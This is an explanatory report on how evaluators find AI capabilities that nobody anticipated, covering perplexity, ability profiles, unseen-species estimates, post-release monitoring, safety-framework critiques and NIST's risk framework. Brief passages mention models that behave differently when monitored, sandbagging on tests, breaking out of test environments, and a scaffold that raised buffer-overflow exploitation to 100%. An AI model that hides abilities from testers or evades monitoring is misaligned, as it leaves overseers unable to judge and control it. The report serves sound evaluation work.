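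This approach could detect progress in areas that no benchmark covers, but it doesn't identify the new skills. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He adds that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a response from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

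OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the charted results for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so improvements that would normally have arrived gradually may have arrived together. If so, the steep fall is partly catch-up, and extrapolating it far into the future would be a mistake.

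Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a break in early 2026 to match the steep fall. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note of 5 December on this mismatch. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance to reason. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while log-perplexity barely changes, and the balance between the two kinds of progress in OpenAI's models has changed over time.

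Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had responded to OpenAI's proposal a day earlier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss, which expresses the same quantity, is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it takes no account of the reinforcement learning that follows, so it misses much of what makes models capable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

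| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | about 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. The scores come from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks and, according to the *Epoch AI* notes, is not directly comparable with the public one. But the gaps are large enough that the choice of benchmarks probably doesn't account for them.

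In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity doesn't measure. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and used linear regression to predict their scores on Epoch AI's index from log-perplexity and release date. Among models with equal log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (95% interval: 35% to 75%) wasn't reflected in perplexity. The share may differ for the leading companies' private models.

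Comparisons between companies are also difficult because models divide text into tokens differently. Two models that each give a word a probability of 25% predict it equally well. But if one treats the word as a single token, its log-perplexity is 1.39, while a model that splits the word into two tokens averages a better-looking 0.69 per token. Ivanov corrected for this, and Davidmanheim reports that OpenAI staff consider the adjustment easy. Deliberate manipulation would be harder to correct. Ivanov points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

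Perplexity is therefore a reasonable sign that a new model may have abilities worth looking for, but a poor basis for concluding that it has none, since o3's abilities improved a great deal while its log-perplexity hardly changed.

### Abilities without a scale

Ability profiles are most likely to fail when a task requires something that no scale describes. For example, Zhou and colleagues left out auditory processing because it doesn't apply to language models. If a tester used their scales for a model that takes sound as input, the tester might rate recognising a worn bearing from engine noise as requiring a little knowledge and almost nothing else. The profile would then predict success even if the model couldn't distinguish the sound of a worn bearing from that of a good one.

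The robot tests by Artificial Analysis suggest that such a prediction could be badly wrong. Putting laundry into a washing machine requires little logic and no specialised knowledge, so a profile built mainly from written questions could easily predict success, but no model managed it.

A tester can discover a missing scale by comparing predictions with results. Suppose an assessor gives a system a 90% chance of identifying the fault in each of 50 engine recordings. The expected total is 45, so if the system identifies only 12, chance can't plausibly explain the gap, and the tester should look for an ability that the profile doesn't include. Likewise, if the assessor predicts 5 successes and the system gets 40, the system has a strength that none of the scales describe. The tester can then write a rubric for the new ability and add it to the others.

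This makes profiles useful for recognising surprises, because testers can compare results with the profile's forecast. But a profile can't direct testers to a strength that no scale describes, so it can extend open-ended testing without replacing it.

Another problem is that an AI system's skills may not cluster as human skills do. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why a short exam can predict so much about them. Training a model intensively on one subject can break this link. Extra training on code made Codex much better at programming, but there is no reason to expect the same improvement in medicine.

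Separate scales handle this better than a single number if skills still cluster within each scale. If a system can solve a long logic puzzle but can't follow a simpler argument in a different form, a single level for logical reasoning will be misleading about both tasks. The system's curve should reveal this. A useful scale produces a curve that starts high and falls steeply, while a scale that doesn't fit the system might show 60% success at level 1 and still 50% at level 4. A tester who sees such a flat curve should test the tasks of interest directly instead of using the curve to make predictions.

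Zhou and colleagues found that ratings based on human ideas of ability predicted the successes of 15 language models, which is some reassurance. But the scales may fit these models because all 15 learned largely from human writing. Evaluators would need separate evidence that the scales apply to a system that acquired its skills in another way, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself.

A profile also depends on the test conditions, so testers who want to predict what a system will do in use should test it with the tools and token limits its users will have.

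## Estimating what testing has missed

However well testers choose their tests, they can run only a finite number of them. The incompleteness argument concludes from this that they can never establish everything a system can do. It has three premises:

- People could give the system an unlimited number of tasks.
- Any set of tests includes only a sample of those tasks.
- Tools and prompting methods improve after a test, so the system may later succeed where it once failed.

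Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make a version of this argument for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They accept that a system's success on a test sets a lower limit on what it can do, but argue that no test result sets an upper limit.

### Every capability, or every capability of one kind

The number of possible tasks is practically unlimited. A model that recognises 100,000 different tokens could receive 10^500 different prompts of only 100 tokens. But many tasks can depend on the same ability. There are infinitely many additions, and a few hundred well-chosen ones are good evidence that a calculator can add. Such evidence is weaker for language models, which can be good at one task and bad at a similar one, as GPT-4o was with logic puzzles and short sums. The unlimited number of tasks therefore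 doesn't prove that there are too many abilities to test, but it does mean testers have to rely on patterns across tasks.

Testers can make estimates from a sample, as pollsters do. Barnett and Thiergart agree that a model's score on some cybersecurity questions predicts its score on others from the same set, but they object that real tasks don't come from that set. Nobody has a list of all possible tasks from which to draw a random sample, so testers can easily miss rare situations. If an ability shows up in one of every 10,000 prompts that testers write, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it.

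*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that testers cannot reliably tell a safe model from an unsafe one by its answers alone if the model behaves differently in some situation and they run too few tests to expect to encounter it. The paper also proves that testers who can examine the model's internal activity can overcome this limit.

Tools built after a model is tested can greatly increase what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart describe GPT-4 Turbo's results on buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data beyond the memory a program has set aside. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, the model exploited 5% of them. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The 5% figure correctly measured the model with its original tools, but it was a very poor guide to what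 people could soon do with it.

The incompleteness argument therefore holds for claims about every capability, with any tools people ever build. Decisions about safety usually need a narrower claim, such as "over the next six months, nobody with $10,000 and no hacking experience could use this system to take over a well-defended company network". This specifies the kind of ability, its severity, the user, the resources and the period. Testers still can't prove it, but they can recruit such users, give them the money and see how far they get. NIST is consulting until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", how much a system adds to what people could do without it.

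Narrower claims don't remove the problem of unanticipated abilities, because somebody has to decide which kinds of ability to make claims about. A developer could test a system's hacking and biology skills thoroughly and still miss a danger it never thought to test for.

### The unseen-species method

Ecologists have long had to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If N observations include n₁ species seen exactly once, then

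chance that the next observation is a new species ≈ n₁ / N

Suppose a tester gives a system 1,000 probes, each of which shows one kind of ability, and 60 kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next probe will show a new kind is 60/1,000, or 6%. The reasoning is that a probe picked at random from the 1,000 has a 6% chance of showing a kind that none of the other 999 showed, so it would have looked new to someone who had seen only those. The next probe is in almost the same position, except that it follows 1,000 probes instead of 999.

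The number of kinds still unseen depends on how rare they are, so a 6% chance of something new doesn't mean that the tester has found 94% of all kinds. If each unseen kind turns up once in 1,000 probes, about 60 remain, but if each turns up once in a million, about 60,000 remain. Counting the kinds seen exactly twice can help distinguish these cases, because there should be about 30 in the first and almost none in the second.

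The estimate holds only if the next probe comes from the same source as the earlier ones. A thousand written questions can't be used to estimate what would happen if someone connected the system to a robot arm. The probes also have to be independent. The automated search by Lu and colleagues therefore can't support a simple estimate, because their scientist model's tasks were meant to differ from earlier ones. It is also unclear what to count as a kind, since the same search produced 1,330 new tasks that fell into only 25 groups.

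The formula counts every new kind of ability equally, whether it is writing limericks or designing a pathogen. Dangerous abilities may also turn up less often than average in ordinary probing, because they take more expertise to bring out. A tester can make a separate estimate for dangerous abilities, but would probably have too few examples for it to be precise.

A related method uses two teams that search separately. If one finds 20 dangerous abilities, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's discoveries. If it has also found half of all the dangerous abilities, its 15 imply a total of about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. But teams with the same training tend to find the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of undiscovered abilities too low.

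### Counting the theorems a model can name

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied the unseen-species method to nine language models. They asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 theorems, checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and merged different names for the same theorem. They then counted how many theorems each model had named once, twice and so on.

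To estimate how many more theorems would appear if they asked t times as many questions again, they used a smoothed version of the Good-Turing method:

N_unseen(t) = h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + … + h_k n_k, where h_s = −(−t)^s · P(Bin(k, 1/(t + 1)) ≥ s)

Here n_s is the number of theorems named exactly s times, and k is a cut-off that excludes the very common ones. Without the probability on the right, setting t = 1 gives n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − …. If 60 theorems appeared once, 20 twice and 10 three times, the first three terms would predict 50 new ones from doubling the number of questions. Li and colleagues set t to 100. Without the probability, the weight on n₃ would then be a million, so a tiny change in the counts would change the estimate enormously. The probability shrinks these weights. It is the chance of at least s successes in k trials that each succeed with probability 1/(t + 1).

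| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share named |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| **GPT-4o** | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but the method estimates that GPT-4o knows more, because a larger share of GPT-4o's output consisted of rarely repeated names. In a similar experiment with diseases, Llama 3 70B named 1,777 and was estimated to know 7,564. Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, though seven of the nine models were above that range for theorems.

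The researchers tested the method by hiding part of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the part they used, while the estimates in the table extend a hundred times beyond the data.

Some of those estimates can't be right. Mistral 7B's estimated total was 1,723 for diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 for all diseases, which include them. DeepSeek-V3's was 241 for theorems but only 203 for all mathematical concepts, which include theorems. The method is therefore better evidence that testing has missed some of a model's knowledge than of how much it has missed.

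The results also depended on how the researchers queried a model. Clearer instructions, requests for longer lists and settings that made the output more varied all tended to raise both the number of theorems named and the estimated total. The method only works for items that a program can count and check. Li and colleagues point out that naming a theorem isn't the same as understanding it, and that even counting the proof techniques a model knows would be difficult. Hacking skills would be harder still to divide into countable items.

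### A gap between two boundaries

Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, proposes measuring coverage without counting kinds. The tester sets an inner and an outer boundary on what a system can do with a fixed budget. The inner boundary contains what the system has demonstrated, and the outer one is large enough to contain everything it could do. The gap between them shows how much is still unknown, and the tester can stop when the gap is small enough.

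In the simplest case, with only one kind of task, suppose a system has shown a 60% success rate and the tester has evidence that no permitted prompt or tool could raise this above 75%. The gap is 15 percentage points. Reporting "between 60% and 75%" is more informative than reporting "60%", which many readers would take for the maximum. Liu's version covers many situations at once and guarantees that, if the gap is small, the tester can also predict the system's best result under new scoring rules that were not used in the tests, provided the situations and possible actions stay the same.

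The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The tester needs a complete, finite list of situations and actions, and each test has to find something close to the best the system can do within the budget. The outer boundary is therefore only as reliable as the elicitation, and Barnett and Thiergart say testers can't confirm that a test has come close to the system's best. A tester who believed that the original tools showed the best GPT-4 Turbo could do would have drawn the outer boundary near 5%.

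The number of tests can also become impractically large. For ten situations with two possible actions in each, and a gap of 0.1 on Liu's scale, the proof guarantees success with about 3.5 × 10^22 tests. Far fewer might be enough in practice, but Liu proves that the number needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of situations.

For open-ended use, Liu proves that the worst-case error is half the share of use that the tests leave out. If the tested situations make up 90% of what users do, the error can be up to 0.05 on a scale where the maximum is 1. If no situation occurs twice, the worst-case error stays at 0.5 however many tests the tester runs, which is no better than assuming that the system chooses between two actions at random. This result allows behaviour in one situation to be unrelated to behaviour in any other. Real systems are more regular, which is why ability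 profiles work at all, but testers have to find out by experiment how regular they are.

Even without the proofs, testers could report the level the system has demonstrated, the level they believe it can't exceed, their reasons for that belief, and the kinds of task for which they have no upper estimate.

### Testing that continues after release

Many abilities have come to light only after people started using a system, as GPT-3's web pages did.

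| System | What people found | Approximate time after release |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | It could paint with a robot arm | 1 week |
| **GPT-3** | It could build web pages | 1 month |
| **GPT-4 Turbo** | It could exploit most buffer overflows in a benchmark | 7 months |
| **GPT-3** | It could solve harder problems by reasoning step by step | 19 months |

The last figure ends at the publication of a research paper in January 2022, but some users may have noticed the effect earlier. These four cases can't show the typical delay, because the table can include only abilities that somebody has found. Abilities that are still undiscovered have had the longest delays so far, so an average of the known cases would be too short.

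*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) similarly notes that developers usually see the full range of a model's unwanted behaviour only after many different people have used it. Release is therefore part of testing, whether or not the developer plans it that way. Developers can learn more from release, and at less risk, in several ways.

**Staged access** means releasing the system to a small group first. If one person in 100,000 would try a task, as in the earlier example, a first stage with 1,000 users has a 1% chance of including such a person, and a second stage with 300,000 has a 95% chance. The developer can stop after each stage. But early users are often selected companies, which may try different things from the public, and a user who discovers a way to do harm may not report it.

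**Usage analysis** looks for new patterns in what people ask a system to do. It can reveal tasks that no tester thought of and whether users keep requesting them, which would suggest that the system does them well. But a conversation log doesn't show what happened afterward, such as whether a user who received a chemical procedure ever tried it.

**Incident reports** describe harm or near misses, so they are most useful for abilities that somebody has already misused. For surprises before release, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends ten voluntary practices to follow when an agent takes significant actions during training or evaluation that nobody told it to take. They include notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

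**Bounties** are payments to outsiders for what they find. Most reward a specific result, such as getting past a safeguard. To find abilities that nobody has thought to list, a developer would have to pay for surprising results in general, and a panel would have to judge how surprising and serious each one was.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, examine why this work is difficult. Their report, NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten US agencies. It covers monitoring of every kind, from server faults to effects on society, but several of its challenges bear directly on finding new abilities:

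| Challenge | Effect on finding new abilities |
|---|---|
| **Little sharing of incidents** | A company that sees a surprising ability may not know where to report it |
| **Poor visibility** | A model's developer may not know what other companies' products do with it |
| **Missing baselines** | Nobody can tell whether an ability is new or was always there |
| **Fast changes** | A new version or tool may arrive before anyone has studied the last one |
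| **Unclear user intent** | A log shows what a user asked for but not why |
| **Deceptive behaviour** | A system may act differently when it detects monitoring |
| **Open-weight models** | People can modify and run copies where the developer sees nothing |

One workshop participant said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Public incident databases don't solve this, because each uses its own criteria and participants said incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Companies also have little incentive to publish information that could embarrass them or get them sued, and closer monitoring can intrude on users' privacy. Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' views and published findings, so their report shows which problems people in the field recognise, but not how many abilities have gone unnoticed because of them.

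### Whether developers will notice what matters

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, criticises five of these frameworks, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. MIRI published the article in a series where writers give their personal views. Companies have since revised some of the frameworks, but the main criticism concerns their structure.

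Collman and colleagues argue that the frameworks depend on somebody noticing a specific problem before it is too late. A company lists the routes to disaster that it can foresee, then tests for the capabilities those routes require. This doesn't protect against a route that nobody foresaw, or a test that misses a capability on the list. They write that mature industries assume they have probably missed something important. The oil industry, for example, has procedures for investigating near misses to identify and document unknown risks.

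Collman and colleagues give Anthropic's framework as an example. In it, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat left out of its tests posed a substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody understood the subject well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding of a risk doesn't make it small. They add that capabilities tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may also have crossed unlisted ones.

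**Safety margins** are one way to handle surprises about how strong a listed ability is or when it will arrive, but they have to be wide. If a company had planned to act when GPT-4 Turbo exploited 20% of buffer overflows, a result of 5% would have looked comfortably safe, and the new scaffold would have taken the model far past the threshold without further training. Barnett and Thiergart add that warning signs may not appear before the dangerous ability, since one improvement could produce both.

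**Inability evidence** can rule out even routes that nobody has listed if the system lacks something every route requires. A system that loses track of its plan after a few minutes can't run a week-long cyberattack on its own, whatever technique it uses. Such requirements are hard to find. Collman and colleagues suggest that deep practical knowledge of biology, a strong ability to learn new skills, or very good long-term planning might each be enough to help create a pathogen, so a system weak in one might still succeed through another. The argument also gets weaker as models improve, because there are fewer basic things they can't do.

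When the risk is misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evidence of inability could work in principle, if testers are better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, including access to fine-tuning and to versions without safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues note that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance, so testers looking for the upper limit can spend their money on a few expensive attempts with human help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that testers make as much effort as a motivated attacker would, but says there is no clear point at which to stop.

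The evidence is weaker for a system that might act against its developer. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model cooperated with the test.

**Limited access** is the strongest protection against unknown abilities, because it doesn't require anyone to identify them. A system that can't reach the internet can't attack a distant server, even if it has a hacking skill that no one has thought of. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can also withdraw it after discovering a dangerous ability. But restrictions can fail, and models have already broken out of test environments. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a determined state could steal the weights of leading models, and that a dangerous model could cause harm during training or internal use, before its developer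 has decided who gets access. Limited access also slows the discovery of unknown abilities, because fewer people are trying out the model.

These answers make a good case for releasing a system in stages when its weights are secure and its developer can withdraw it. They are much weaker for open-weight models and for systems powerful enough to cause a disaster before release. They also don't provide the number that Collman and colleagues called for. The frameworks Collman and colleagues reviewed neither estimated the chance of missing a dangerous capability nor set a limit on acceptable remaining risk.

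A developer could use its own record to make a rough estimate. Suppose it has found 20 serious capabilities in its past models, and three were not on its list when testing began. That suggests about 15% of serious capabilities fall outside the list, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 38%. The true share is probably higher, since the record leaves out capabilities nobody has found yet. A new model may also not resemble the old ones. Even so, Collman and colleagues think developers should put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and update it as they learn more.

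## Placing these methods in the Map and Measure functions

Collman and colleagues criticise safety frameworks that AI companies wrote for themselves. NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework for any organisation that designs, deploys or uses AI, including one that only buys a product built on somebody else's model. The agency released it on 26 January 2023 (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework* web page). Following it is voluntary, but Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) point out in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* that insurers and courts may expect developers to show reasonable use of it as part of taking due care.

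### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out four functions. An organisation makes its policies and assigns responsibilities under Govern, identifies risks under Map, and assesses them under Measure. Under Manage, it decides what to do about the risks, including whether to release the system. Each function consists of numbered outcomes, 18 in Map and 22 in Measure, and NIST suggests actions for each outcome in a companion Playbook.

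The table lists the outcomes that bear most directly on capabilities, with methods from earlier sections that can help an organisation achieve them:

| Outcome | What the organisation does | Methods that help |
|---|---|---|
| **Map 1.1** | Documents the system's purposes, potentially beneficial uses, users and settings, and its own assumptions about them | Free exploration, usage analysis |
| **Map 2.1** | Defines the tasks the system will support | Capability claims that include conditions and a success rate |
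| **Map 2.2** | Documents the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will use and oversee its output | Ability profiles |
| **Map 5.1** | Estimates the likelihood and size of each identified impact | Expert red teams, forecasts, incident reports |
| **Map 5.2** | Collects outside feedback, including on unanticipated impacts | Staged access, bounties |
| **Measure 1.1** | Chooses how to measure the risks listed under Map, and documents those it will not or cannot measure | Benchmarks, estimates of what testing has missed |
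| **Measure 2.3** | Measures performance in conditions like those of real use | Tests built from recent conversations, realistic token limits |
| **Measure 2.5** | Shows that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results generalise | Repeated runs, checks of construct validity |
| **Measure 2.6 and 2.7** | Evaluates safety and security | Elicitation, fine-tuning to remove sandbagging |
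| **Measure 3.1** | Regularly identifies and tracks existing, unanticipated and emergent risks | Open-ended testing, monitoring after release |

Most of these outcomes concern risks and impacts, and a capability is only one part of a risk. An ability to find flaws in software becomes a risk when somebody could use it to attack a system that matters. NIST also uses "emergent" more broadly than researchers who study scaling. An emergent risk can be any risk that arises or is discovered over time, whether or not the capability behind it appeared suddenly in larger models.

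### Measuring an incomplete list

Once Govern is in place, an organisation may carry out the functions in any order, but NIST expects most to start with Map and then go on to Measure or Manage. This order is a problem for unanticipated capabilities because Measure assesses the risks listed in Map, and a capability that nobody expected can't be listed until somebody tests for it. Measure 1.1 is about choosing metrics for the risks from Map, and eight of the 13 outcomes in Measure 2 refer back to what the organisation identified in Map. A team could achieve all of these outcomes and still miss the system's most dangerous capability.

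A simple calculation shows the effect on a risk estimate. For each listed use u, let p(u) be the number of attempts a year, s(u) the share that succeed and h(u) the harm each success causes. Then

estimated risk = Σ p(u) × s(u) × h(u), summed over the listed uses

Suppose the listed uses add up to $200,000 of expected harm a year. The system also has an unlisted ability that people would try to misuse twice a year. Each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and each success causes $1 million of harm. That adds $400,000 a year, so the true figure is $600,000, three times the estimate. Better tests of the listed uses would give more precise estimates of their success rates, but the total would still omit the $400,000.

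NIST's framework addresses unexpected risks mostly at a late stage. Manage 2.3 covers responding to a previously unknown risk after someone has identified it. Measure 3.1 covers unanticipated risks, but the evidence it mentions is the system's performance after deployment. No outcome in the Core explicitly calls for a search for unplanned capabilities before release.

The closest passage is in NIST's Playbook. *Map*, the chapter on that function, suggests that organisations establish ways to check for capabilities "in excess of those that are planned for", and revisit earlier steps if they find any. This is one of 16 suggestions under Map 2.3, an outcome about the scientific integrity of testing. The Playbook is voluntary, and organisations can choose which outcomes to work on, so a busy team could easily overlook this suggestion.

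Other advice in the chapter suits narrow systems better than general-purpose ones. NIST says risks are easier to map when a system's task is clearly and narrowly defined, which helps the developer of a program that reads X-rays but not the developer of a model that can attempt almost anything. NIST also suggests that organisations consider a "no-go" decision if mapping a system's risks is prohibitively difficult. Read strictly, this would count against releasing any model whose uses nobody can list.

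### Where discovery belongs

The simplest argument for putting discovery in Map is that finding an unknown capability identifies a risk, which is Map's purpose. Map informs the first decision about whether to go ahead, and NIST suggests using the estimates from Map 5.1 to decide how much testing each risk should get, so a capability found early can affect both decisions. Map also involves testing, since NIST says that designers define a system's knowledge limits and testing then confirms and refines them.

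But much of Map takes place before there is a system to test. No planning meeting before GPT-3's training could have established that the model would build web pages. Map and capability testing also require different skills. For Map 1.2, NIST recommends a team with expertise in subjects such as law, sociology and public policy as well as engineering. Such a team is well placed to judge how a capability would affect people, but it may not know how to give an agent the right tools or read a long record of its actions.

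The case for Measure starts from the fact that discovery is an experiment. Somebody has to run the system, record what happened, repeat the test and judge the result. NIST deals with test tools, uncertainty and independent assessors under Measure, and NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook's chapter on that function, includes several suggestions for testing beyond the intended use:

- trying scenarios that differ from the operating environment (Measure 2.5)
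- stressing the system beyond its known limitations and putting it in extreme conditions to see how it responds (Measure 2.6)
- using red teams to find mismatches between claimed and actual performance (Measure 2.7)

These tests mostly check whether a system does worse than expected, whereas an unanticipated capability means that it does better. Overloading a coding assistant with requests may show how it breaks, but not that it can design proteins. Measure 3.1 is a better fit, but NIST placed it in a category about tracking risks that the organisation has already identified. If a discovery stays within Measure, it may be recorded in a test log without anyone rating its impact or reconsidering who should have access to the system.

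A loop would use both functions. Testers would search for capabilities with Measure's methods and add whatever they find to Map's list. The organisation would rate each new capability's impact under Map, then measure it properly. NIST's text supports this arrangement best, because it describes the process as iterative, with cross-references between functions, and makes users responsible for continuing to apply Map as a system's capabilities change. The suggestion under Map 2.3 also goes from checking for unplanned capabilities to revisiting earlier steps.

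A loop can fail if each team assumes the other is responsible for it. An organisation can prevent this by using Govern 2.1, which covers roles and lines of communication, to name the person who must add discoveries to the list. Deciding how much to search is harder. NIST advises matching testing to the likelihood and size of each impact, but nobody can estimate either for an undiscovered capability, so the organisation needs some other basis for deciding how much to search.

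### Proposals to assess generality

Researchers had suggested such a basis before the framework existed. When NIST asked the public what the framework should contain, Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed an "assessment of generality", meaning an assessment of how broadly people could apply or adapt a system. A system that nobody had assessed for generality would count as less trustworthy. A highly general system would get a deeper and more continuous risk assessment that looked further ahead and covered more uses beyond the intended ones. Ideally, the generality assessment would be quick and cheap for the many narrow systems and would identify the few general ones.

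Brown (2021), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, also wanted generality on NIST's list of characteristics that affect trustworthiness. Brown's main argument was that AI risk management had typically relied on knowing how people would use a system, but the developers of a general system can't know this, because the public is easily more creative than they are. Brown concluded that a risk calculation should not require "use" to be certain or even defined, and asked for red teaming of unexpected uses. In the calculation above, that would mean adding a term for uses nobody has listed, but Brown doesn't explain how to estimate it.

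Both submissions leave open how to measure generality. Brown cites Hernández-Orallo's measure, which rewards consistency, so a system that solves only trivial tasks can score high even though it needs little searching. A system with scattered successes on hard tasks scores low, even though it is more likely to surprise its developers. An organisation setting a search budget would do better to use breadth as the Berkeley researchers meant it.

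NIST did not adopt generality as a characteristic of trustworthy systems. Its *Executive Summary* (2023) lists qualities that include validity, safety, security, transparency, privacy and fairness. Some of the underlying concern did reach the final text, where NIST describes the framework as independent of any particular use case and lists anticipating risks beyond intended use among the benefits of consulting widely under Map.

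In a paper last revised in February 2023, Barrett and Hendrycks' group at Berkeley recommends a profile for general-purpose AI, which is a version of the guidance written for that kind of system. The profile would place most of the burden on the few developers of large models and very little on the makers of narrow products. The group says developers of large models typically train a model, analyse it, customise it and analyse it again before release, so it puts risk identification under Map both before and after training. It puts red teaming for emergent properties under Measure, and suggests using other models to generate some of the test cases.

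Together, these recommendations form the loop. Barrett and colleagues warn that detecting dangerous emergent capabilities may become harder or even impossible as systems advance. Partly for this reason, they recommend, under Manage, that developers consider increasing training compute by no more than three times per step and testing the model after each one.

A thousandfold increase would take seven such steps. If a developer trained every model from scratch, the smaller ones would together cost about half as much as the final one, a substantial expense for earlier warnings. The steps would help most with skills that begin to show before they become dangerous. They would help less with a skill that goes from near zero to reliable within one tripling, though testers would at least encounter it in a smaller model than they would without the steps.

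Berkeley researchers later published a full profile for general-purpose AI, and its January 2025 version keeps this division. Map 1.1 covers reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses, while Measure 1.1 covers red teaming to find dangerous capabilities and other emergent properties. This goes well beyond NIST's wording of Measure 1.1, which concerns risks already listed under Map. The change is useful because the profile's Measure 1.1 includes an instruction to search for such capabilities, whereas NIST's includes only an instruction to choose metrics.

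### One model through the loop

Suppose a company trains a model to write and repair software for business customers, and has not thought of hacking as a risk. A real company in 2026 would list hacking from the start, because Map 5.1 draws on incident reports and past uses of similar systems. A risk that surprised one developer can therefore become one that all the others expect.

| Stage | Outcome | What the company does |
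|---|---|---|
| **Intended uses** | Map 1.1, 2.1 | Before training, lists completing functions, repairing bugs and writing tests |
| **Open-ended testing** | Map 2.3 | After training, gives four programmers and a "scientist" model three weeks to try tasks that are not on the list |
| **Discovery** | Map 2.3 | Asks the model to tidy up an old program that opens images, and sees it point out a memory flaw and write a file that exploits it |
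| **Impact rating** | Map 1.1, 5.1 | Adds flaw-finding to the list, and rates the benefit to customers as high and the possible harm from attackers as severe |
| **Elicited measurement** | Measure 1.1, 2.7 | Tests 100 unfamiliar programs with known flaws, with safeguards off, suitable tools, a generous token limit and up to ten attempts each |
| **Result** | Measure 2.5, 2.7 | Finds that the model exploits 6 flaws at the first attempt and 19 within ten |
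| **Untested areas** | Measure 1.1 | Records that it did not test phones, industrial equipment or attacks across several computers, and explains why |
| **Decision** | Manage 1.1, 1.3 | Releases the model to a few existing customers, with safeguards against writing attacks |
| **Retest triggers** | Map 5.2, Measure 3.1 | Tests again after further training, a new tool or scaffold, a credible outside report, or six months |

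The impact rating determines which success rate to use. An attacker can practise on a private copy of a program without setting off an alarm, so the company should judge the danger by the system's success on 19 of the 100 programs within ten attempts (95% interval roughly 12% to 28%). The first-attempt rate of 6% would be more relevant to a defender whose monitoring shuts out an attacker after one failure. A tester who knew only that "security" was on the list would have no reason to prefer either rate.

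If the company had done all its mapping before training, it would never have put flaw-finding on the list. The model would have done well on tests of completing functions and repairing bugs, and the company would have released it to everyone. If the company had left discovery to its testers alone, they might have recorded the exploit as an odd result from a cleanup task, since nobody had asked them to rate its impact.

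Under Measure 1.1, NIST suggests documenting which risks an organisation will not measure and justifying each omission. Without this record, a later reader can't distinguish an area the company tested and found safe from one it never examined. The reasons also help the next team decide what to do, such as buying industrial equipment the company lacked or checking its judgement that a risk was small.

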